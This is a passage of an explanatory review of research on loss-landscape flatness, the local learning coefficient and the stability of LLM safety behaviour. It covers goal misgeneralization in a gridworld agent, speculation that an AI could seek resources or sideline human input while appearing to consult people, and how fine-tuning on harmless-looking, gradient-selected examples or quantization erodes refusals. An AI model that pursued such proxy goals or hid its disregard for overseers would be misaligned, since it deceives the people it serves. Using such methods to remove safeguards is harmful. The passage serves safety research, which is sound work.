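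With one weight and a loss of w², the loss stays within ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of that range is 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range 100-fold and the second only 10-fold. The Hessian can't distinguish w⁴, w⁶ and a completely flat line, because the second derivative at the minimum is zero for all three, but their LLCs are 1/4, 1/6 and 0.

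The LLC, in turn, does not reflect differences in curvature that the Hessian measures. The wide and narrow valleys, with curvatures of 2 and 200, both have an LLC of 1/2 because their ranges shrink at the same rate as the tolerance falls, with the narrow valley's range always a tenth as wide. Curvature affects only the constant in the formula. A network can therefore be sharp in the usual sense and still have a low LLC.

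If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the LLC is half the number of weights. Redundant directions lower it, so twice the LLC is roughly the effective number of weights. The LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error, so it is a more precise version of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box.

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. Such changes include rescaling layers and mixing attention weights in the way that can change adaptive sharpness. The two-weight network has an LLC of 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

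But two networks that compute the same function can have different LLCs. Suppose a network computes a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) from two unrelated inputs, and the desired output is always 0. Setting a to 0 achieves this whatever the other weights are, and gives an LLC of 1/2. Keeping a at 1 requires both b₁ and b₂ to be 0, which gives an LLC of 1. The LLC depends on how a network stores a function as well as on the function itself, so it doesn't fully satisfy P2.

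### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the minimum with a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step combines a small downhill move, a pull back towards the trained weights and some random noise. The estimate is:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the minimum)

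n is the number of training examples, and β, usually 1/log n (all logarithms here are natural), sets the weight of the loss relative to the noise. If we ignore the pull towards the trained weights, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for a loss of w² and 1/4 for w⁴. It also gives 1/2 for 100w², because the sampler stays closer to the minimum in a steeper valley, which cancels the effect of the steepness. Average-case sharpness uses noise of a fixed size, so this cancellation doesn't happen.

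The pull makes the cancellation imperfect. With nβ at 1,000 and a pull of strength 200, a direction with a curvature of 200 adds 0.50 to the estimate, one with a curvature of 2 adds 0.45, and one with a curvature of 0.02 adds only 0.05. Nearly flat directions therefore count almost as if they were completely flat. For the two-weight network, the estimate is 0.45 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), so rescaling changes it slightly.

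Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLUs or similar units. These are the most realistic networks whose exact LLCs are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights, even at minima found by ordinary training.

Nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so its estimates are useful only for comparing similar networks. In those comparisons, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is encouraging for P1, but it doesn't show that the lower LLC caused the higher accuracy.

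### Fit against complexity

In Bayesian statistics, the LLC determines how a learner trades accuracy for simplicity. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights. After n examples, it multiplies each probability by e^(−n × loss), where the loss is that setting's average over the examples.

To find the total probability of the region around a minimum, we add up the probabilities of all the settings in it. Settings whose loss is more than a few multiples of 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing. The total is therefore roughly e^(−n × loss at the minimum) times the volume V(1/n), and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula, apart from smaller terms:

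free energy ≈ n × loss + LLC × log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. A worse fit raises a region's free energy in proportion to the number of examples, n, while complexity raises it only in proportion to log n, so the region that fits better becomes more probable once there are enough examples.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.1 higher than another but an LLC 100 lower. The two are equally probable when 0.1n = 100 log n, which happens at about n = 9,100. With fewer examples, the simpler solution is more probable despite its higher loss. The odds switch abruptly, from about 36,000 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution at 9,000 examples to about 1,500 to 1 against it at 9,200.

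The gap in loss depends on how often the training data distinguish the two solutions. If distinguishing examples become 100 times rarer, the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the simple solution stays ahead until there are about 1.4 million examples. If no example distinguishes them, as when Alice's friends always meet in restaurants, the simple solution stays ahead no matter how much data there is.

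### The mouse and the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extend this theory to agents. They replace the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. They treat weight settings with lower regret as more probable, and prove that the free energy formula still holds. The proof needs an assumption that is met, for example, when actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal strategy. For solutions that are only locally optimal, the proof needs another condition, which must be checked case by case.

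They tested the theory on a simplified version of the mouse-and-cheese task from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid surrounded by walls. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, reduced by 2% for every extra step. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of the training episodes and in a random cell in the rest. A convolutional network sees the whole grid and chooses each move.

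The behaviour changed in stages. It stayed roughly the same for long periods and then switched quickly, and each switch lowered the regret and raised the LLC. The table gives averages over 25 networks:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
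| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

In phase 2, the mouse competently pursues a proxy goal. A count of the possible positions shows that a mouse that behaves this way reaches the cheese in 57.5% of training episodes, but in only 29% when the cheese is always placed in a random cell. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, a developer who stopped training after 2,000 updates would have got this mouse.

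So the solution with the wrong goal was the more degenerate one, meaning that its weights had more spare directions. This is probably because heading for the corner takes less information. A mouse in phase 1 can ignore the picture, and a mouse in phase 2 needs to know about the cheese only when the cheese is up and to the left. Elliott and colleagues note that Langosco and colleagues had also suggested a bias towards simplicity as the main cause of goal misgeneralization.

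In this case the problem is already visible in the reward, so nobody would need the LLC to spot it. When we add up the discounted rewards over all positions, heading for the corner has 0.37 more regret than seeking the cheese. With that gap and the LLC difference of 203, the formula gives a tie at about 4,600 episodes. If the cheese were in a random cell in only 1% of episodes and the LLCs stayed the same, the regret gap would be 0.006, which is easy to overlook, and the tie would come at about 420,000 episodes. These figures leave out the smaller terms in the formula and assume that training behaves like Bayesian learning, so they only illustrate the scale of the effect.

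Abdel Sadek and colleagues reached a related conclusion without using geometry. They proved that an agent that always pursues the proxy can pass as near-optimal if the share of training levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the shortfall in reward a developer tolerates. Their remedy changes the training data instead of looking for flatter solutions, using an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent has the most regret. In theory, an agent that does well against a perfect adversary can't have learned the proxy. In their experiments, practical versions helped but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

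The LLC estimates rank the phases clearly, but they shouldn't be read as exact LLCs. Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000, so each estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret among the sampled networks. The three means correspond to rises of about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.33. The largest is close to the 0.37 regret from heading for the corner, so the sampler had moved far enough to ruin much of the cheese-seeking behaviour. Regret also has an upper limit, so it can't rise as much for an agent that already does badly.

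In every run, the estimate also fell gradually during phase 3 while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network coming to store the same strategy more simply. Two mice with the same goal can therefore have different LLCs depending on how long each has trained.

The corner phase isn't inevitable either. The agents went straight from phase 1 to phase 3 when the reward fell by only 1% per step and the cheese was in a random cell in at least 60% of episodes. Agents that only see cheese in the corner learn the goal of reaching the corner.

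### The argument that simple goals are dangerous

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the general version of this argument. In its example, a developer's training data specify the intended behaviour so completely that it is the single best solution. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network that has really learned them would have a high LLC. A rule of thumb that fits most of the data would have a lower one. Under the free energy formula, the rule of thumb can then be more probable than the intended solution at any realistic amount of data. Compressing a model to run on a phone could worsen this problem, because compression trades some accuracy for lower complexity.

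Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns that training data contain whether or not anyone wants them there. One is that resources and influence are useful for almost any goal. Elliott and colleagues add that for an agent trained in many environments, a single habit of acquiring resources might be simpler to store than a separate strategy for each. Another pattern is that people often make worse decisions than a very capable AI would. An AI that learned this could sideline human input while appearing to consult people.

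A theorem supports the step from "simpler" to "more probable", but none supports the claim that good values are complex and bad ones simple, and neither paper measures the LLC of an aligned or misaligned language model. The mouse starts from random weights, so it has to learn to find the cheese from scratch. By the time anyone trains a language model to be helpful, pretraining has already exposed it to a great deal of text about what people want. Learning to do what the user wants might then take only a small change to the weights, while learning a collection of shortcuts might take a larger one.

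Baines and colleagues' ship experiment fits this view. The same kind of ambiguous examples led the model to follow the charter or seek profit, depending on which documents it had trained on beforehand. Which goal is simpler probably depends on what the model already knows. If so, we can't infer from the gridworld result which goal the bias favors in a chatbot.

### Grokking, where the simple solution is right

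In other experiments, a low LLC goes with good generalization. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on new data late in training, as Fan and colleagues' modular arithmetic networks did.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues studied the same kind of task in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). They trained a two-layer network from 100 random starts to add numbers modulo 53, and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The LLC rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new sums rose sharply, and overall it closely followed the loss on new sums. The LLC therefore indicated when the network had begun to generalize, while the training loss did not.

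They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which rose and fell with the LLC until grokking ended, then began to climb while the LLC kept falling. This helps explain why Fan and colleagues saw basins shrink as their networks generalized. A network can become simpler, with more weights that do nothing, while its loss becomes more sensitive to changes in the weights still in use.

The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking comes from the paper's measurements, and its theory is less convincing. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC, and derive formulas for both. For the network in their main experiment, the formulas give between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorizing and about 80,900 for generalizing, the reverse of the order they describe. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing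 formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second layer's weights. The generalizing figure would also be lower if the trained network used only some of its neurons.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a study by Carroll and colleagues that found the stages in the reverse order. Transformers had to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. They first approached a general method with a lower LLC and later settled on memorized answers with a higher one. Here, too, the solution with the lower LLC was the one that generalized.

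In both of these cases the alternative to the general rule was memorization, which uses many weights. In the gridworld the alternative was a rule even simpler than the intended one. The LLC could therefore warn a developer that a model has memorized its safety examples, but it can't show that the model has learned too crude a rule from them, which is the usual failure in goal misgeneralization. The new sums in the grokking experiments also came from the same source as the training data, so the results support P1 but don't test P3 or P4.

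### Objections to the theory

One objection is that a low LLC needn't mean a simple function. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse describes a model with 15 weights that represents polynomials. He argues that its structure gives a complicated polynomial more redundant directions than a simple one, so a Bayesian learner would favour the complicated one.

This can happen with a single weight θ. Suppose the output is a slope times the input, and the program computes the slope as 7 + θ³. If the right slope is 7, the loss near the minimum is proportional to θ⁶ and the LLC is 1/6. If the right slope is 0, the LLC is 1/2. By this measure a slope of 7 is simpler than a slope of 0, only because of how the program stores slopes. Skalse concludes that the way a network's architecture maps weights to functions is what matters, and that we learn little about this from singular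 learning theory.

Daniel Murfet, a co-author of several of the LLC papers, accepted much of this in the comments on Skalse's post, agreeing that such models can exist and that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks generalize well on natural data. In his view, the LLC measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct solution within a given network, which is different from the length of the shortest program for the function. Skalse and Liam Carroll, who joined the discussion, both expect the LLC and ordinary simplicity to be correlated in real neural networks. This guess seems reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

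Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The free energy formula is exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. For the formula to be accurate, a network with a huge number of weights could need an astronomical amount of data. The exact LLC can also depend on a tiny term in the loss. For w⁴ + 0.0001w², the exact LLC is 1/2 because the second term dominates very close to the minimum, but only at tolerances below about 0.00000001. At any tolerance an experiment is likely to use, the loss behaves like w⁴ and the estimate will be close to 1/4.

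Vaintrob thinks the theory's predictions fail in two cases, modular addition and approximating a large matrix by a product of smaller ones. He still values the experiments, and regards the estimated LLC as a useful physical quantity, like a heat capacity, whether or not the theory explains it. The gridworld and grokking results also seem best read as measurements of how networks respond to noise at a particular scale. These measurements don't depend on the infinite-data limit.

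The last objection is that developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. Skalse doesn't think this matters much, since the two often give similar results. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relationship is unknown, and use the Bayesian theory only as a source of predictions to test. Grokking shows that the results can differ greatly. When two solutions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data should favour the one with the lower LLC from the start, but a network trained by gradient descent can stay at the memorizing solution for a very long time. Training may therefore not find the goal that is most probable under the Bayesian theory.

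### Changing the data instead of the weights

Sharpness and the LLC both describe how the loss responds to changes in the weights. To study how values carry over to new situations, it is more natural to ask what happens when the data change. Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced susceptibilities in *Structural Inference* (2025) to try to measure this near a trained network.

The name comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. Here the field is a small change in the mix of training data. The response is the change in some chosen quantity, such as the loss on a benchmark, averaged over the weights that a Bayesian learner would consider near the trained network. For one training example, and apart from a constant, this is:

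susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the example − average training loss)

Researchers can estimate a susceptibility without retraining, using the same kind of sampling as for the LLC. Suppose the sampled networks that do better than average on one example also tend to do better on the benchmark. The two losses then have a positive covariance and the susceptibility is negative, so giving that example more weight should lower the benchmark loss. Unlike sharpness, a susceptibility is specific to a behaviour and a change in the data, and its sign indicates whether that change should raise or lower the measured loss.

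Most of the early results came from small models. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), researchers have used susceptibilities to separate the functional parts of a small transformer and to sort tokens into interpretable groups. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation, starting from a desired change in the model and working out which change in the data should produce it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies susceptibilities outside language and also measures responses starting from data mixes other than the training mix.

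*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the first practical test on a large model, a reward model built from Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. Like many reward models, it tended to score long and heavily formatted answers higher. This is a mild proxy goal, since people often prefer such answers in the training data, but not always because of their length or formatting.

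Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark with an easy part, where the better answer is longer or more formatted, and a hard part, where the worse answer is longer or more formatted. They computed how each training comparison affects the loss on each part, then reweighted the comparisons to make the model worse on the easy part and better on the hard part, and trained it again. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed, and its accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

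Two further findings suggest that the method detects real features of the data. The new weighting made the model much worse on a group of safety prompts that it should have answered. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed the cause with another experiment. Weightings computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly reduced it in Llama 3.1, a model from a different family.

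A susceptibility is still a prediction from samples taken around one trained network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* points out that the framework doesn't address whether the response would be the same if training actually continued. Wang and colleagues' retraining partly answers this for reward models, but their method worked because RM-Bench already separates style from quality. A proxy that nobody has thought of would have no such benchmark, and so no response to measure.

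## How stable safety behaviour is when the weights change

Susceptibilities predict the effect of changing the training data. A finished model's weights can also change directly, for example when a customer fine-tunes the model or compresses it to run on a cheaper computer. Flatness should be most useful for questions of persistence, such as whether the model's refusals survive these changes. Refusals survive large random changes to the weights, but much smaller changes in certain directions can remove them, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes moves the weights in those directions.

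### Drawing a safety landscape

A safety landscape is a map of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests as its weights move. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew such maps in four steps:

1. Choose a direction by drawing a random number for every weight. Rescale these numbers so that, in each layer, a full step is as long as the layer's own list of weights.
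2. Move the model's weights by a fraction α of a full step.
3. Send the altered model 80 harmful requests and record the attack success rate, which is the percentage it doesn't refuse.
4. Repeat for about 20 values of α and plot the results.

The curve is f(α) = S(w + αd), where w is the list of weights, d is the direction and S is the attack success rate. Using two directions gives a surface. Setting d to the difference between two models' weights, such as those of a chatbot and its fine-tuned version, shows the attack success rate at points between them.

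Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four open models in random directions: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. After small changes, each model refused about as reliably as before. With larger changes, the attack success rate rose abruptly. The researchers called the region before this rise a safety basin. The basin was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

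The outer parts of these maps can be misleading, because a program judged refusals by looking for typical phrases. With α at 0.5 in either direction, Llama 2 produced gibberish, which contains no such phrases and so counts as a successful attack. At 0.25, the model still refused to help spread computer viruses, but at −0.25 it answered fluently, so it can become unsafe before it stops producing coherent text. The basin also appeared when a separate safety model judged the answers.

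### What VISAGE predicted

Peng and colleagues summarize a landscape with a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate)

The average covers α values drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, excluding any point where the attack success rate is 100%. The result is the mean over three random directions, because adding more hardly changed it.

Because VISAGE leaves out those points, it measures a basin's depth and can miss its width. Suppose one model refuses everything until α reaches 0.1, another does so until α reaches 0.4, and each refuses nothing beyond its threshold. Both score 100, although one basin is four times as wide. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest studying width in future work.

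Llama 3 had the highest VISAGE score, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models to test whether the score predicts durability. After training on a small set of harmful examples, Llama 2 (85.3) and Vicuna (73.3) both complied with more than 85% of 520 harmful requests, though Llama 2's rate was 1 to 4 percentage points lower.

A comparison of two models is very little evidence, because a coin toss would have picked the more durable one half the time. An ordinary safety test before fine-tuning would also have picked Llama 2, which complied with 0.2% of the requests, against 2.5% for Vicuna. The paper also gives two different scores for Vicuna with its default instructions, 73.3 and 77.4.

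Peng and colleagues also conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside the basin. This is true by definition, since the basin is the region where the model is safe. It is more useful to know how far fine-tuning can move the weights before the model leaves the basin, which depends heavily on the direction of the change.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared random directions in weight space with the most damaging ones and with those that fine-tuning follows. It mapped the landscape for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as safety. Chen, Wei and colleagues added noise of the same size to every weight instead of scaling it to each layer, so their basin widths can't be compared directly with those of Peng and colleagues.

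Every ability had a basin along random directions. Qwen2.5-7B refused every harmful request until the noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.001. Its coding score fell gradually from 88% to 74% as the standard deviation rose to 0.004, then dropped sharply to 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 barely had one, while the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

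Chen and colleagues sample random perturbations and conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. That level seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper, where the raw safety score is constant only up to 0.001 and the basin size calculations use 0.003.

Even at a smaller noise level, the statement covers only random directions, and training doesn't move the weights in a random direction. In a space with 7 billion dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. Dangerous directions could be so rare that random sampling would never find one, yet training could still move the weights directly along one.

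Chen and colleagues found such directions by using optimization to search for the most damaging one. In all three models, the landscape along that direction looked like a cliff, and the smallest step they tested destroyed every ability they measured.

Fine-tuning directions lay in between. Moving Qwen2.5-7B towards its official long-context version was about as harmless as moving it in a random direction. The basin was narrower along the direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers. It was also narrower along the direction from fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws than along the one from secure code. Fine-tuning on such flawed code can cause emergent misalignment.

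Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether safety behaviour will survive a weight change. Noise of 0.003 in each of 7 billion weights adds up to a total distance of about 251. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on Alpaca moved Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.25 or 3.1, depending on the learning rate. They also cite an experiment by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in which one pass through Alpaca raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The models differ, but a basin hundreds of units wide in random directions doesn't make a move of a few units safe.

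Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds in every direction, including the worst. It concerns a model whose weights carry random noise of size σ, and compares its average score before and after fine-tuning:

score after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(score before) − distance/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the score before fine-tuning is 90% and σ is 0.003. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.003, the score can't fall below 61%. If it moves them by 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is only 2%. Even the gentler Alpaca run moved them 25 times as far as that, which makes the guaranteed minimum practically zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

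In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the safe and dangerous directions in advance. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version and called the result the alignment direction. Safety held over long moves along this direction but fell quickly along a harmful one, a pattern they call a "narrow safety basin". Their method penalizes the part of each fine-tuning update at right angles to the alignment direction. This probably blocks a lot of harmless movement too, because random directions are also almost at right angles to it, and Peng and colleagues found that models stay safe when moved in random directions.

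### Are basins peculiar to safety?

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety. They moved Llama 2's weights along one random direction and scored the model on algebra, US history and foreign policy questions. Its scores changed gradually, with no flat floor or sudden edge. But Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and later for models that process images.

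According to Chen and colleagues, the difference comes from the scoring. Peng and colleagues scored each refusal as yes or no, but measured the other abilities by the probabilities the model gave to answers. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, its basin disappeared too and the landscape became smooth.

Suppose a model always gives its most likely reply, and the probability of a refusal falls from 95% to 55% as its weights change. The model still refuses just as often, because refusing is still the most likely reply, but the loss, −log p, rises from 0.05 to 0.60. If one more small change in the weights takes the probability below 50%, the model answers instead of refusing.

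Chen and colleagues argue that basins reflect more than this threshold. They used random noise to make nine altered copies of Qwen2.5-7B and asked each one for help hacking a government database. Every copy refused, though in different words, so the meaning of the reply was more stable than its wording. However, they made each copy pick its most likely next word every time, which deployed chatbots usually don't do. A chatbot with a 55% chance of refusing would appear safely inside the basin on the map, but it would comply in nearly half of its conversations.

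Chen and colleagues have the better case in the original dispute, because they used the same kind of score for every ability and tested several models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still repeats the older claim that safety and capability have fundamentally different landscapes. It also presents VISAGE as correlated with resistance to fine-tuning, which the comparison of two models can't establish.

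The floor of a basin isn't always flat, either. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that random noise in the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model with the highest VISAGE score in Peng and colleagues' ranking, raised its attack success rate. Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory, also raised it. The damage grew with the strength of the change, and was more severe when both the weights and the numbers passing between layers had only 4 bits each. Companies routinely quantize models, so it matters whether safety behaviour survives quantization even if nobody fine-tunes the model.

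### How harmless fine-tuning can bend towards trouble

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that curvature explains why training on something harmless, such as arithmetic, could move the weights in a dangerous direction even if only a few such directions exist. Fine-tuning may begin at right angles to the dangerous directions and then bend towards them.

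The effect appears even with two weights. Suppose u matters for a new task and s matters for safety, and both start at 0. The safety loss is 100s², which has a curvature of 200, the same as the narrow valley. The fine-tuning loss is −u + us. Its slope in s is zero at the start, so training at first changes only u. Once u is positive, the slope in s is also positive, and training pushes s below zero.

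Let t be the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, u is about t and s is about −t²/2, so the loss of safety is about 25t⁴:

| Training time | u | s | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.64 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The first gradient's component in the dangerous direction is zero, so checking it would not warn a developer of the damage, and blocking it would do nothing.

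Springer and colleagues generalize this to a full network. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is its Hessian, the weights move by approximately:

−tg + ½t²Hg

The first term is the initial direction and the second is the bend. Three conditions together make up what they call the alignment instability condition:

- Low-rank sensitivity: almost all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a small number of directions.
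- Initial orthogonality: g has almost no component in those directions.
- Curvature coupling: Hg does have a component there. Its size, weighted by the curvature of the safety loss, is at least γ.

Under these conditions, movement into the sensitive directions grows with t². The loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. In the two-weight example, γ² is 200, which gives the same 25t⁴.

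Low-rank sensitivity also explains how a wide basin and a cliff can exist in the same model. If 1,000 directions out of 7 billion are sensitive, about one seven-millionth of a random step's squared length lies in them. A short step aimed at those directions can therefore do a lot of harm even though a long random step does little.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Springer and colleagues assume that the original model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of safe replies, though they say weaker conditions would be enough. They also assume that the losses are smooth and that training follows plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, whereas most developers use Adam. The result holds only near the starting point, for an unspecified length of time, and it measures safety by the probability of the ideal replies rather than by the number of refusals.

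Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but it is inevitable only if all three conditions hold. Nobody has measured the coupling γ for a real model and task, and Springer and colleagues say that calculating the necessary curvature still takes too much compute.

Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They estimated the curvature of the safety loss from 100 safe replies, separately for each block of weights, and found that a few directions accounted for most of it. This supports low-rank sensitivity, but the method favours that result, because 100 replies can reveal at most 100 curved directions if each reply contributes one gradient.

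Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, offer some independent support for the view that safety has its own separate region. They looked for the neurons most closely related to safety and changed them in the most damaging way. Fewer than 0.5% of these neurons accounted for over 80% of the rise in the worst-case loss. But not all researchers accept this view, as *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites a case study titled "Safety subspaces are not linearly distinct".

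Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models and had another language model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests, from 1 (harmless) to 5. They updated either all the weights or only low-rank adapters. These are the scores for the ordinary datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, adapters | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, adapters | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
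| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

For the last row, the researchers used gradients to select the Alpaca examples most likely to damage safety. None was openly harmful, but Llama's harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to 3.70 when training changed all its weights, and barely changed with adapters. Harmless data often damaged safety in these experiments, but not always. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but with adapters Llama scored 1.10 after training on summaries or maths, slightly below its original 1.11.

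To predict the damage, they calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of the change in weights lies in directions where safety is sharply curved. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It failed for the selected Alpaca examples, the most interesting case because they look ordinary. It also had no clear relationship with harmfulness for adapters, which many customers use. A developer can calculate the score without running safety tests, but only after fine-tuning, because it requires the change in weights.

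None of the main experiments tests whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The bending mechanism is plausible and would explain why a check at the start of fine-tuning can be falsely reassuring, but it remains a theory.

### Moving a model away from the edge

The basin picture suggests a remedy, which is to move an aligned model deeper into the safe region before anyone fine-tunes it. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, did this without any further training. They trained Llama 2 on human preferences about safety and then:

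1. subtracted the weights of the original model from those of the aligned one, which leaves the change that safety training made;
2. broke that change in each weight matrix into simple patterns, ranked by size, and kept the six largest;
3. added 1.25 times those patterns to the aligned model.

In effect, the model goes farther in the main directions that safety training had already taken it. Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and measured its attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the unmodified model with a few safety examples mixed into the data:

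| Fine-tuning data | No protection | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 11% | 0% | 0% |

LoX made a large difference to safety and only slightly reduced maths accuracy. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model solved 36.5% of the problems with LoX and 37.1% without it. The safety examples worked at least as well on these datasets. However, only someone who controls the fine-tuning can add them, whereas a developer can apply LoX before releasing a model's weights.

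LoX was less effective in other tests. For a Mistral model, it only lowered the attack success rate after training on Alpaca from 69% to 66%. Raising the learning rate on GSM8K removed the benefit for Llama 2, and after two passes through the data the model with LoX was less safe than the one without it. Pushing the weights too far also made models produce nonsense.

Perin and colleagues attribute the improvement to a flatter region. In their plot of attack success rates along two chosen directions, the aligned model sits in a narrow valley close to the unsafe zone, and LoX moves it to a broad flat area. But they didn't measure curvature. Their experiment doesn't rule out that LoX works simply because fine-tuning has farther to go before it reaches the unsafe zone, even if the area around the model's original position was just as flat.

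Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of flatness. They trained one small language model normally and another with random noise added to its weights at each step, which favours weights that still work when they shift. Fine-tuning both on Alpaca raised the loss on the original web text from 2.97 to 3.37 for the noise-trained model and from 2.94 to 3.49 for the other. The flatter model therefore forgot less, and it learned the new task about as quickly. However, each model had only 127 million weights, and the test measured text prediction rather than refusals.

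A flat loss on harmful replies, which is a different loss from the one on refusals, can also protect safety. *Antibody* (2026) describes training a model so that the loss on harmful replies is high but flat, which leaves later training with little slope to follow.

### Does a wide basin help with new kinds of request?

All of these experiments change the weights and check whether a behaviour persists. We can't infer from a wide basin around a model's chat refusals what the model will do when it controls an email account. None of the studies above measures basin width across a set of models and compares it with their behaviour on new kinds of request, though a few of the results provide indirect evidence about how the two are related.

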